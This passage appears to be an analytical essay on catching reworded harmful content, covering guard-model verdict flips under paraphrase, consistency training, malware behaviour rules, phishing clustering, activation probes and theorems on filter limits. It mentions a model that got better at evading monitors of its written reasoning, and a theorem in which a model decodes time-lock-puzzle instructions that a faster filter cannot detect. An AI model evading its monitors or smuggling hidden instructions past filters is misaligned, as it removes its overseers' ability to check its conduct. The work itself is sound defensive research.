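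Such imperfect paraphrases may be fairly common. On a standard test of sentence similarity, human raters judged only 64 per cent of the pairs that Qwen accepted as equivalent to be close in meaning. Accepting only Qwen's most confident answers raised this to 92 per cent, but Qwen then found just 7 per cent of the equivalent pairs. Pinneri and Louizos describe this stricter filter as optional, so some of the flips they counted may be reasonable responses to a change in meaning.

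### One flip in a set

The number of paraphrases in a set affects the flip rate even if the guard stays the same. Suppose each paraphrase has a probability q of changing the verdict, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of n paraphrases does so is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If each paraphrase independently has a 5 per cent chance of flipping the verdict, the chance of at least one flip is 23 per cent for five paraphrases, 40 per cent for ten and 64 per cent for twenty. Conversely, a flip rate of 50 per cent could mean that each paraphrase flips the verdict 13 per cent of the time in sets of five, or 3.4 per cent of the time in sets of twenty. Paraphrases by one model resemble each other, so the real rate probably grows more slowly with the size of the set. Even so, the 75 per cent for the smaller Llama Guard is not the chance that a given rewording changes its verdict.

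*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), which tests models that score robots' progress on a task, reports both the share of cases with contradictory scores anywhere in the set of paraphrases and how often a single paraphrase's score disagrees with the original wording's. For a safety classifier, the single-paraphrase rate matters more when someone sends one message, but a developer worried about persistent misuse needs the rate for the whole set.

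Pinneri and Louizos also wrote a set of refusals by hand, which avoids the doubts about Qwen's paraphrases. Llama Guard 8B gave every refusal an average score above 0.95, but some individual scores were much lower. "Let's move on to another topic, shall we?" averaged 0.96, yet after one user's prompt it scored 0.98 lower than the standard refusal, or close to zero.

Guards are often given the prompt along with the response but told to judge only the response. *Safety Reconstructed* calls the prompt's unwanted influence "prompt leakage". It paired the same refusal with different prompts and found that the verdict changed in about 30 per cent of cases for WildGuard and several other guards, and in 6 per cent for its own guard. A guard may therefore accept a paraphrase after one question and reject it after another, so some of the changes in verdict between paraphrases may come from the combination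 of prompt and wording.

### Training on paraphrases

Pinneri and Louizos use the paraphrase sets to train the guards as well as to test them. The guard scores every paraphrase in a set, a rule turns these scores into one target, and training moves each score towards it. If p_i is the score of paraphrase i and p̂ is the target, training minimises the average distance

L = (1/n) Σ_i |p_i − p̂|

The method needs no human labels and changes only a small number of added weights. Its success depends on the target.

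If training uses the average score as its target, a few very high scores can outweigh the majority. Suppose the guard gives five paraphrases of one response scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.95 and 0.98. It has rated three of them unsafe, but the average is 0.51, so training would move all five towards a score just inside the safe range.

The researchers' skew-aware rule looks at the shape of the distribution. It first converts each score to log-odds, z = log(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out the scores near 0 and 1. It then calculates Bowley's skewness from the quartiles, the values that divide the sorted log-odds into four equal parts:

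B = (Q3 + Q1 − 2 × Q2) / (Q3 − Q1)

B is positive if the upper quartile is further from the median, Q2, than the lower quartile is, which indicates a tail of unusually high scores. In that case the target is a low value, such as the 25th percentile. If B is negative, the target is a high value, such as the 75th percentile. If the distribution is roughly symmetrical, the target is about the 40th percentile. In the example, the quartiles of the log-odds are −1.39, −0.85 and 2.94, so B is 0.75 and the target is the 25th percentile, which is 0.20 as a probability. The guard would learn to rate all five paraphrases as unsafe.

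The rule can also make a guard more permissive, although Pinneri and Louizos call it conservative. If the scores were 0.02, 0.05, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, B would be −0.75 and the target 0.80. If the response was harmful, the guard would learn to pass the two wordings it had caught. In both examples the target follows the majority of the scores, which helps only if the guard scores most wordings correctly.

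The comparison with averaging supports the skew-aware rule. Training towards the average produced very few flips, but it reduced accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of responses with human labels, by about 1 per cent, and some guards no longer rated any response as confidently unsafe. A guard that called everything safe would never flip but would be useless. Training towards the median also lowered accuracy. The skew-aware rule raised accuracy in five of the six guards and barely changed it in the sixth, with an average gain of 1.6 percentage points. ShieldGemma remained poor. Its larger version judged 47.7 per cent of the responses correctly before training and 49.1 per cent afterwards, so its verdicts would be of little use even if they were consistent.

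*reWordBench* (2025) keeps the labels in the training objective instead. It deals with reward models, which score the quality of a chatbot's answers. For a prompt x, an answer y with a known score s, and a paraphrase ỹ, it minimises the average of

(R(x, y) − s)² + α × (R(x, y) − R(x, ỹ))²

The first term penalises wrong scores, and the second, weighted by α, penalises different scores for answers with the same meaning. Without the first term, the model could become consistent simply by giving every answer the same score. Training on paraphrases also made the models more robust to other changes in the input. However, this method needs data with scores, a requirement Pinneri and Louizos wanted to avoid.

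### How much the training helped

Pinneri and Louizos report that the average flip rate fell by 45 to 81 per cent after training, depending on the guard. Four of their six post-training averages do not match the rates they list for the three bands. The difference is small for the two ShieldGemmas, but recalculating from those rates changes the larger Llama Guard's reduction from 45 to 37 per cent and the larger Granite Guardian's from 67 to 81 per cent.

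More seriously, these averages give each band the same weight, so a few dozen sets in the unsafe band count as much as the more than one thousand in the safe band. The average can also fall when no verdict changes. Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfident models, divides a score's log-odds by a constant. If the constant is 5, a score of 0.20 becomes 0.43, which moves a response from the unsafe band to the ambiguous one but leaves it below 0.5, so the verdict stays the same. For the larger ShieldGemma, this correction alone lowered the average flip rate from 29.8 to 1.1 per cent, although the same sets flipped as before.

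Pinneri and Louizos explain this effect but report flip rates for only two groups, divided at a score of 0.5. Among responses that a guard first rated unsafe, training reduced flips in all six guards, for example from 79 to 37 per cent in the smaller Llama Guard and from 59 to 50 per cent in the larger one. Among responses first rated safe, flips increased in five of the six guards, including from 0.5 to 1.6 per cent in the larger Llama Guard. The safe group is probably much larger, so the total number of inconsistent sets may have risen.

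Training thus made the guards' rejections more stable and most of their approvals slightly less stable. A developer might accept this, since a missed harmful text can do more damage than a false alarm. But the result is more modest than the reduction in the averages suggests.

Training also changed how well the guards' confidence matched their accuracy. If a well-calibrated guard gives many verdicts with 80 per cent confidence, about 80 per cent of them are correct. Expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell by 28 to 35 per cent in the two Llama Guards and by 8 to 12 per cent in the two ShieldGemmas. It rose in both Granite Guardians, which had been the best calibrated.

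### Unseen styles

Training might make a guard consistent only on the kind of paraphrase it has seen. To check this, Pinneri and Louizos had the responses rewritten in four exaggerated styles absent from the training data. The table shows the percentage of sets that flipped before and after training.

| Guard | Unsafe band, before | Unsafe band, after | Safe band, before | Safe band, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
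| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 58.3 | 37.0 | 6.5 | 10.0 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 84.9 | 27.3 | 13.3 | 17.0 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 20.0 | 16.7 | 18.9 | 26.9 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 27.3 | 16.7 | 49.4 | 30.3 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 42.3 | 18.2 | 9.7 | 4.0 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 54.6 | 25.0 | 11.5 | 10.2 |

The researchers conclude that the improvement generalises. In the unsafe band, the flip rate fell for all six guards, but the numbers are again small. The larger Granite Guardian's fall from 20.0 to 16.7 per cent would fit one flip in five sets before training and one in six afterwards. In the safe band, the rate rose for three guards, including both Llama Guards. In the ambiguous band, it improved for every guard except the larger Granite Guardian.

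Even before training, the exaggerated styles flipped 6 to 49 per cent of the confidently safe sets, compared with less than 1 per cent for ordinary paraphrases. The guards' approvals had looked stable only because the earlier paraphrases stayed close to ordinary prose. Some of the new flips may be justified, since a dramatic style can change a sentence's tone as well as its wording. Pinneri and Louizos recommend further tests with variants written by people.

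### Classifiers in use

Commercial and open moderation tools miss many harmful prompts even when nobody has reworded them to test consistency. In *BELLS-O*, which used 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, Nvidia's Nemotron guard detected 87.6 per cent of the harmful ones, OpenAI's moderation service 74.1 per cent, and Llama Guard 4 70.4 per cent. For harmful responses, Llama Guard 4's detection rate was higher, at 82.3 per cent, and that of OpenAI's service was slightly lower, at 69.9 per cent.

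Classifiers for a narrower range of subjects can do much better. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers of such classifiers write rules about what to allow, and a language model generates training examples from those rules. Anthropic's system screens every exchange with a low-compute check of the protected model's internal activations and passes about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to a larger classifier.

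In December 2025, the researchers ran the system alongside normal traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05 per cent of the exchanges. Its developers had reported 0.38 per cent for the original version of the classifiers. The new figure includes any harmful requests the system flagged correctly, so it wrongly flagged at most 0.05 per cent of all traffic. Most of the flagged exchanges could still be harmless. If 50 in a million exchanges were harmful and the system caught all of them, 450 of the 500 it flagged would be mistakes. The rate is not comparable with the 4.8 per cent on XSTest, whose prompts are designed to look harmful.

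To find what the system missed, Anthropic paid people to try to defeat it. They made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. That is 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the previous generation. One case is too few to prove an improvement. At the old rate, the testers would have expected to find 3.7 vulnerabilities. They would still have found one or none about 12 per cent of the time, even if all attempts were independent, and attempts by the same person are not.

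Anthropic knew about every attempt in these tests and could count the failures, whereas the records from Unit 42 and Barracuda contained only malware and spam that the companies had caught. But the testers could use any method, so the result does not show how the system handles plain rewording. Cunningham and colleagues also do not report a label flip rate. Measuring that rate would require sets of paraphrases like those of Pinneri and Louizos, with human labels and several hundred clearly harmful originals.

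### How far the antivirus comparison holds

Safety classifiers, like signature scanners, depend on the surface of what they examine, but their failures are harder to predict. A changed byte will predictably defeat a file hash, but nobody could have predicted from a guard model's rules that one polite refusal would score 0.98 and another 0.41. Classifiers also have no equivalent of emulation, which can expose a virus's constant body by running it, because a sentence can't be run to reveal its meaning.

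Both kinds of defence also improve mostly after someone finds a way around them. Cunningham and colleagues note that attackers usually develop new methods against defences that used to work, and began their own redesign by testing the previous generation for weaknesses. Adding a signature leaves the old ones unchanged, but retraining a guard can change how it classifies any text, as the additional flips among safe responses show. A developer must therefore repeat the old tests after each update. Some tools may change little. In *BELLS-O*, the detection rates of OpenAI's moderation service differed by at most one percentage point from those measured about six months earlier.

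The main advantage of a guard over a stored hash is that it can generalise to new wordings, but the flip rates show that it does so unreliably.

Developers can also use a language model's variety by having it write many paraphrases of a known harmful response, then training the guard to score them alike. Antivirus engineers, by contrast, had to collect copies of a polymorphic virus and look for what stayed the same. The model's paraphrases may differ less than their number suggests, since post-trained models tend to vary their wording more than their ideas. A guard trained on one model's paraphrases might therefore do worse with another's, as phishing detectors did in the comparison by Chen and colleagues.

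The greatest difference is that a chatbot's developer controls both the source of the text and the filter. Antivirus firms could not change the Mutation Engine to make it write code that their scanners would recognise. A company that runs its own chatbot can adjust the model and the filter together. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using the classifier's signals while the model writes, or training the model to resist attempts to disguise its output. The developer does not control users' prompts, however, and loses control of the model and the filter when someone downloads an open model and runs it without one. The model may also produce the variation without a user's help. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a summary of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests.

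## Detection that does not depend on surface form

When stored patterns fail, defenders look for features that stay the same when the wording or code changes. They look at what a text means, what a program does or who is behind it. A phisher can reword an email completely, but its link must still lead to a page where the victim can type a password. A program that steals files must still open them, however a model has written its code. Finding such features takes more work than looking up a signature, and the broader criteria usually match more harmless content too.

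### Standardising content

The remedy that needs the least computation is to convert content to a standard form before looking for a match. Broder and colleagues did this when they removed capitals and formatting from web pages. Filters must also handle Unicode, the standard that gives every character in the world's scripts a number. Some letters from different alphabets look alike but have different numbers, and some characters are invisible. The filter therefore converts look-alikes to one form and deletes invisible characters, so that texts that look the same to a reader will match.

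*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) reports that one detector of AI-written text, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model, attributed 98.5 per cent of human-written texts containing invisible characters to a machine. After cleaning, the figure was 1.0 per cent. For *Baszta* (2026), a Polish safety classifier, six kinds of altered spelling and characters changed 8.7 per cent of the verdicts, and standardising the text first reduced this to 3.0 per cent. That result overstates the benefit of standardising, because the developers were reversing changes they had made themselves and had already trained the classifier on three of the six.

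The same idea works for code. In *Breaking Obfuscation* (2025), a language model restored disguised JavaScript to a plainer form before other programs classified it, which raised their F1 scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points.

Standardising the characters in a text adds negligible computing time, according to *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026). The drawback is wrong conversions. *Attacking Only Half the Data* compared a short, hand-picked table of look-alikes with Unicode's full list. The full list removed 98.0 per cent of the substituted characters and the short table only 61.8 per cent, but the full list did not restore detection. It also increased false accusations against ordinary human writing for four of nine detectors, while the short table increased them for none. *DeBERTa-ConPara* also found that only the texts being checked should be standardised, because a detector trained on standardised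 texts no longer learns from altered examples.

Standardising text cannot help detect real paraphrases. The library's two drafts contain only ordinary letters, so cleaning them leaves their resemblance at 0.

### Watching programs run

Antivirus emulators ran a polymorphic virus until its constant body appeared, then matched the bytes of that body against known viruses. Behavioural analysis identifies a program by its effects, which stay the same when its bytes change. A sandbox, which is an isolated computer, runs the program and records which files it opens, which processes it starts and which settings it changes.

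In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) used sandbox reports on about 50,000 malicious and 41,000 harmless Windows programs that appeared over thirteen months. Google's Gemini 3 Pro read the reports on malware from the first month and wrote 13,998 rules describing suspicious actions. The researchers discarded every rule that matched a harmless program from that month or failed to work properly, which left 8,648. Among programs from the following twelve months, these rules caught 94.2 per cent of the malware and wrongly flagged 1.6 per cent of the harmless programs.

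Behavioural detection has a clearer advantage when the methods are compared over time. The F1 score of a conventional classifier based on static features, such as file size and imported functions, fell from 0.975 to 0.91 within a year because the malware had changed, while the behavioural rules' performance stayed fairly steady. One program belonged to a family that first appeared four months after training. The static classifier labelled it harmless, but several behavioural rules caught it because it acted like malware from three older families.

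These programs dated from 2019 and 2020, so Gemini's training data might have included information about them. To check this, Saul and colleagues had a newer version write rules from malware first seen in 2026, and the rules caught 93.9 per cent of 589 further samples. The researchers had no new harmless programs to test, so the false-positive rate of the 2026 rules is unknown.

Running a file can take five minutes or more. Some reports contain too little to judge, for example because the program crashed, and most of the malware that the rules missed had such reports. Static features can be extracted without running the file, so Trident, the researchers' full system, takes a vote among the static classifier, the rules and a language model that reads the report. It caught 96.4 per cent of the malware and wrongly flagged only 0.03 per cent of the harmless programs.

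People who open an attachment will not wait five minutes, so security software has to judge a program while it runs on their computers. In *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested detectors that catch about 95 per cent of malware in sandbox records at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. On records from real computers, these detectors caught about 17 per cent, and detectors trained on such records caught about 49 per cent.

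Part of the gap arises because the real computers had recorded only programs that earlier checks could not classify. Adjusting the sandbox test for this lowered the 95 per cent figure to about 60 per cent. Much of the rest comes from programs that act differently on different machines, so behaviour is less constant than it seems. Static checks are still worth running first because they are fast and can work on generated code, as they did on the 200 programs of Hortea and colleagues.

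### Where mail comes from

A mail server can check a message's origin without considering its wording. Under the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), the owner of an internet domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending server adds a digital signature, and the receiver verifies it with a key the domain's owner has published. Under a third standard, DMARC, the receiver compares the verified domain with the address the reader sees, and the owner can ask receivers to reject mail that fails. The checks take little computing, but an organisation that sets them up wrongly may lose legitimate mail. Mail from a dishonest domain owner can still pass, because the checks verify only the domain.

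Links and the pages behind them can connect messages that look unrelated. In *Beyond Isolated Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied emails that commercial filters had let through and that employees of five organisations reported between March 2024 and August 2025. They selected 721 that led to imitations of the organisations' login pages and compared every pair on 17 features. Only one of these was the wording of the email; the others included the date, the sender's network, and the structure, images and scripts of the linked page.

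Each comparison gives a similarity between 0 and 1. The researchers sorted the 17 values from highest to lowest and combined them in an ordered weighted average:

S = Σ_k w_k × z_(k)

z_(1) is the highest similarity, z_(2) the next highest, and so on, and the weights w_k decrease as k increases. With three features and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, similarities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give a score of 0.74, whichever feature has the 0.1. An ordinary average would give 0.63. Two emails can therefore stay linked when one feature changes, and nobody has to decide beforehand which feature matters most.

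Boulila and colleagues linked pairs of emails that scored above 0.82 and treated each connected set as a group. They obtained 27 groups, eight of which contained a single email, and the ten largest contained 92.1 per cent of the emails. The largest group had 291 emails spread over 460 days. Its first and last emails scored only 0.39 against each other, but a chain of closer matches connected them.

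Such a chain can also join unrelated campaigns, and nobody knew the true grouping. The result also depends on the settings. The researchers gave most weight to the five highest similarities and got 27 groups. When they tried four or six and adjusted the threshold to match, they got 19 or 18. Some outside evidence supports the largest group, since 155 of its emails matched web addresses typical of one criminal service, Tycoon2FA, but the same address patterns also produced 36 false matches in other groups.

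The method helps analysts investigate phishing they have already found. All 721 emails were malicious, so the experiment cannot show how many legitimate emails the method would have put in the groups. It also takes a lot of computing, since a program has to open every link in an automated browser and record what the page does.

### Comparing meaning

Boulila and colleagues compared the wording of the emails by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which researchers also use to measure semantic diversity. This method relies on meaning staying the same when the wording changes, so the library's two drafts should have a high cosine similarity even though they share no three-word sequence. A filter could store the embedding of a known scam and flag any message whose embedding is close enough to it.

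How close two embeddings must be to count as a match depends on what other content has embeddings nearby. In the test by Hortea and colleagues, embeddings grouped all the varied versions together for three of the four program parts, but the test included no harmless programs that might have been grouped with them.

The same problem is worse with phishing, because a good imitation of a parcel notice means almost the same as a real one. They differ in who sent them and where the link goes. Embeddings are therefore more useful as one piece of evidence among several, and in the study of the 721 emails no single feature linked the emails in every group. Embeddings may also miss small but important differences, and would probably place the notice with the wrong closing time very close to the correct one.

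An embedding model has to process each message, which takes longer than computing a hash, and the number of comparisons grows quickly when every email is compared with every other. Comparing all 721 emails this way took 259,560 comparisons per feature, and a million emails would take about 500 billion. Comparing a million emails with 1,000 stored scams would take only a billion, but would find only variants of those scams.

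### Reading a model's activations

A chatbot's developer can also look inside the model. As the model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that represents the token in its context. An activation monitor, or probe, is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. The simplest kind computes

p_t = σ(w · h_t + b)

where h_t is the list of activations at token t, w and b are values learned in training, and σ(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)) turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. Developers hope that different wordings of a harmful request produce activations with something in common, and that the probe can learn this invariant.

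Probes take little extra compute because the model already computes the activations they use. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probe did about as well as the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash with less than a ten-thousandth of the compute. Using a probe first and sending only the uncertain cases to Gemini gave a lower error than using Gemini alone, with about a fiftieth of the compute, although the margins of error were wide. Google has since put such probes into use.

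Long inputs caused the most trouble. Suppose that 20 tokens of a 2,000-token prompt are harmful and each get a raw score of 5, while the rest get −1. The average is −0.94, so a probe that averages the scores would let the prompt through. Kramár and colleagues did better with designs that take the highest score, or the highest average over a short window. Training on long inputs would have given similar results but cost more than ten times as much.

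*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built for Beam, a Reflection AI model. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and carries a summary of the conversation from one token to the next. The researchers divided long sessions into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. They trained the probe on more than a million labelled chunks, which taught it to tell a harmful request from the refusal that follows.

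On new sessions, the probe detected 93.1 per cent of the harmful chunks, compared with 72.7 per cent for Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text. The probe also flagged 5.44 per cent of the harmless sessions in this test, many of which resembled misuse, and 0.56 per cent of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. With 64 simultaneous users, running the probe reduced Beam's output by 4.8 per cent, or by 0.6 per cent if the probe ran on its own extra graphics processor.

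The comparison with Kimi K3 is less one-sided than it looks. A language model labelled all the chunks using a long series of questions, and the probe learned from a million of those labels, while Kimi K3 got only a written policy and one attempt at each chunk. The comparison excluded chunks without a clear label. Kimi K3 also flagged only 0.03 per cent of the coding sessions, although it judged each session as a whole. On single requests outside long sessions, the language models outperformed the probe when few false positives were allowed.

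These tests measured accuracy on new conversations, but not whether a probe gives the same result for paraphrases of one conversation. A model computes its activations from the words in its input, so the activations may still reflect the wording. Developers would need sets of paraphrases, like those used to test guard models, to measure how much a probe's results depend on wording.

### An account's conduct

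A single request may reveal little about a user's aims. A provider that keeps records for each account can see how often someone makes borderline requests, how close together the requests come and whether they serve one purpose. This pattern remains even if the wording changes each time. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends logging prompts, outputs and the model's use of tools, looking for unusual patterns, and limiting the rate of requests. It gives no detection rates.

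The records might help even when a classifier is weak. Suppose a classifier flags 1 per cent of an honest user's requests and 10 per cent of an abuser's. It would be a poor filter, because it misses nine out of ten harmful requests. But if the provider reviews every account with at least six flags in 100 requests, and the flags are independent, it will review 94 per cent of abusers and only about one in 1,900 honest users.

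Real requests are not independent. A security researcher may ask suspicious-looking questions all day for good reasons, and would collect flags much faster than other honest users. The method also takes time to gather evidence, and it requires the provider to keep and examine private conversations. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that logs are only as useful as the procedures for examining them. Providers can't do any of this when people run a model on their own computers.

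### When harmful content is rare

A broad rule can raise many false alarms even if its error rate is low. Suppose that 100 of a million messages are harmful, and that a rule catches 90 of them but also flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. It will raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only 90 of the 1,090 flagged messages, or 8 per cent, will be harmful. An analyst who needs five minutes per message would spend about 83 hours on the false alarms.

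If π is the share of content that is harmful, t the detection rate and a the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

t × π / (t × π + a × (1 − π))

The false-positive rate in this example would have to be about 0.009 per cent, or one in 11,000, for half of the flags to be correct. The table applies the formula to Saul and colleagues' detectors, assuming that 100 in a million files are malicious.

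| Detector | Detection rate | False-positive rate | False alarms | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reading the reports | 96.2% | 8.8% | 88,000 | 0.1% |
| Behavioural rules | 94.2% | 1.6% | 16,000 | 0.6% |
| Rules, with the language model for unclear cases | 93.6% | 0.24% | 2,400 | 4% |
| Trident | 96.4% | 0.03% | 300 | 24% |

The detection rates hardly differ, but the language model alone would produce 88,000 false flags alongside its few correct ones, so Saul and colleagues considered using it alone impractical.

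Harmful content can be even rarer than in the example. In the organisations that Boulila and colleagues studied, employees reported about 200 of every million delivered emails, and security staff confirmed only six of those as malicious. Employees certainly overlooked some malicious emails, but a rule with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent would still raise 1,000 false alarms per million emails.

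A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it confirmed only one in fifty of the 1,000 false alarms and 85 of the 90 correct flags, 81 per cent of the remaining flags would be correct. Cunningham and colleagues arranged their classifiers this way. The first stage only passes exchanges on and does not block them, so fairly frequent mistakes are acceptable there. They also found that probes and separate classifiers seem to pick up partly different signals. The combined system cost a fortieth as much to run as one that put every exchange through a full language-model classifier.

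### Cohen's proof

Better detectors can lower these error rates, but no detector can be right about every program. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved this for viruses, which he defined as programs that infect others by inserting a copy of themselves, possibly a changed one. The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that there is a program D that examines any program and always answers correctly whether it is a virus.
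2. Then somebody could write a program P that first asks D about P itself. If D answers "virus", P infects nothing. If D answers "not a virus", P infects another program.
3. If D answers "virus", P is harmless and D is wrong. If D answers "not a virus", P is a virus and D is wrong again. D therefore cannot exist.

Cohen argued that judging programs by their behaviour does not avoid the problem. Under his definition, a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) acts as a virus when it compiles a new version of itself. Whether it does so depends on its input, so judging its behaviour perfectly would require judging the input perfectly. A sandbox can still record an infection that takes place, but it cannot guarantee what the program will do with every other input.

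A useful detector is still possible, because the proof rules out only one that never errs. Cohen pointed out that a suitable scheme can detect any particular virus, although later theorists described some self-changing viruses for which every such scheme must make mistakes. Cohen suggested looking for events that are rare in normal use and reporting them when they exceed a threshold, while accepting some false alarms and some misses. Most methods used today make the same compromise. Cohen later published his theoretical results, together with experiments, in the journal article *Computer Viruses* (1987).

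### Filters that are faster than the model

Cohen's detector fails however much time it has, whereas *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines filters that have too little. Its theorem concerns what happens when a prompt filter uses much less compute than the model it protects, as developers want.

It relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve, even for someone with many computers. The best-known kind, called RSW after its inventors Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, asks for

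s = r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two secret primes p and q, and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. The solver has to start with r and square it t times, one step after another. The maker knows p and q and can replace the exponent 2^t by its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

With p = 5, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the solver starts with 2 and squares ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 55 each time, and gets 16. The maker knows that (p − 1)(q − 1) is 40, so he or she can reduce the exponent from 1,024 to 24 and get the same remainder from 2^24. This saves little work here, but with large primes and a t of a trillion, the maker needs only a few thousand steps. Nobody has proved that solvers have no shortcut, although decades of experience suggest it.

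The theorem states that if such puzzles exist, then for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there are a model and a source of harmful prompts that no filter running much faster than the model can tell apart from the innocent ones. The proof constructs a contrived model by adding a procedure to an ordinary one. The procedure treats each prompt as a possible container for a puzzle, spends a long time solving it, and follows any forbidden instruction that emerges. On almost all innocent prompts, the modified model behaves like the original. The filter cannot solve the puzzle in time, and without the solution a harmful prompt looks like an innocent one. The innocent prompts must be varied because a puzzle cannot be hidden in a source with only a few possible prompts.

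The full theorem is narrower than the summary in two ways. First, Ball and colleagues prove it only for RSW puzzles and leave other kinds for future work. Second, "much faster" has a specific meaning. If the model needs about t steps, the theorem covers only filters whose running time grows more slowly than t^ε, for some unspecified ε between 0 and 1, so it does not cover a filter that takes half as long as the model. If ε were 0.5 and t a trillion, the filter would have to take fewer than roughly a million steps.

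Two more theorems also cover slower filters, including some that take longer to run than the model. However, they assume that somebody has built the model to collude with attackers, so that it either shares a secret key with the person who writes the harmful prompts or has a published key for that person to use.

The result on output filters also holds for filters that run for longer than the model, but it requires a special definition of harm. Ball and colleagues construct a function that solves a puzzle hidden in the model's answer and uses the solution to rate whether the answer is harmful. Neither the model nor the filter can use this function. The theorem therefore shows that a filter cannot detect harm that depends on something it cannot feasibly compute. It does not apply to an answer that any competent reader would recognise as dangerous, and Ball and colleagues note that output filters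 are easy to build when harm is easy to determine.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters without access to a model's internals cannot make it safe. This follows from the theorems as a statement about guarantees for every possible model, but it does not mean that filters for existing chatbots must fail often. We cannot predict how many ordinary harmful prompts a filter will miss from a proof that one bad case exists, just as we could not have predicted from Cohen's proof the 94.2 per cent that behavioural rules caught. Ball and colleagues answer the charge of artificiality with an example from 2016, when thieves took more than 60 million dollars through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that experts had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. The example is a good reason not to rely on a prompt filter alone, but it does not show how often such filters fail.

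The main theorem also does not rule out effective monitors with about as much computing power as the model. These would be expensive, and Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would use an untrusted model if a trusted one of similar ability were available. Probes may need less computing power, because they read the results of computation the model has already done. If the model has to solve a puzzle before it can follow a hidden instruction, the solution must pass through its activations. The theorem does not rule out a probe that detects the solution there, but nobody has proved that a small probe could.

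## What alignment training could change

A model's developer can change what the model writes, while a filter must handle whatever text or code it receives. The developer could train the model to refuse harmful requests, to word its answers more uniformly, or to vary them only when a user needs variety, and could also watermark its text. Researchers have measured how training affects variety and how variety affects filters, but they have not yet retrained a model and checked whether a filter then catches more of its output, so any claim that a change in training would help a filter is an inference.

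### Refusal

If a model declines to write a scam, there are no variants for a filter to miss. Refusal works when a request reveals its purpose. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), an account of groups the company had banned, reports that OpenAI's models consistently refused outright malicious requests. But much of the activity fell into what the company calls a grey zone, with requests to translate a text, modify code or create a website. These can be innocent or harmful depending on the context.

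OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to write and translate messages to targets of investment and romance scams. The company began its investigation after a lead from WhatsApp, which suggests that evidence from outside the chatbot can be useful.

A request to make a reminder about an unpaid invoice more polite looks the same whether or not the invoice is genuine. A model given only this request must refuse honest and dishonest users equally often, so its detection rate equals its false-positive rate. If one such request in 1,000 comes from a fraudster, a model that refused them all would turn away 999 honest people for each fraudster. Further training cannot help, because the request does not contain the information the model would need. The provider may have that information in the account's history, and OpenAI says it looks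 for patterns of behaviour rather than judging single exchanges.

A newer kind of training focuses on the safety of the answer instead of the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes one such method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. According to the paper, conventional refusal training is brittle because it depends on the intent implied in a prompt. It works poorly on dual-use subjects such as biology, where a general answer may be harmless but a detailed one dangerous. The new method trains the model to be as helpful as a safety policy allows, so it may give only a general answer. The paper reports better safety on dual-use prompts and about the same safety on openly malicious ones.

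This approach suits subjects where the harm depends on how detailed the answer is. It would probably do little about the invoice reminder, which is harmful only when someone sends it to a person who owes nothing.

Refusals can also depend on wording, as guard models' verdicts do. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests models on sets of prompts that keep the task fixed and change the apparent intent. A model should help fully with the benign version, give limited help with the dual-use version and refuse the malicious one. Some models looked safe on average but behaved inconsistently within these sets, and minor paraphrases could change their responses. A developer who reports only an average refusal rate may therefore miss this inconsistency.

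Stricter refusals would also hinder defenders. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it for scams. A model trained to avoid anything resembling a scam might stop helping people who paste in a suspicious message and ask whether it is genuine.

### Narrower wording

If a model always expressed an idea in the same words, a filter could catch many of its messages with a single stored pattern. Current post-training doesn't produce this uniformity. In the Olmo 3 models, outputs became more similar in meaning but kept much of their variety in wording. Under the reward formula, wordings that earn equal rewards also stay as likely relative to each other as they were before training.

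*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), a paper on restoring variety, shows the same pattern in six sample answers from the model Qwen3-8B, which was asked for a well-received book that often appears on lists of the best books. All six named *To Kill a Mockingbird*, but no two were identical. A reader would get only one suggestion from them, yet a filter that hashes whole answers would need six records. A phrase filter would do better, because five of the six opened with the same sentence, most of which repeats the question.

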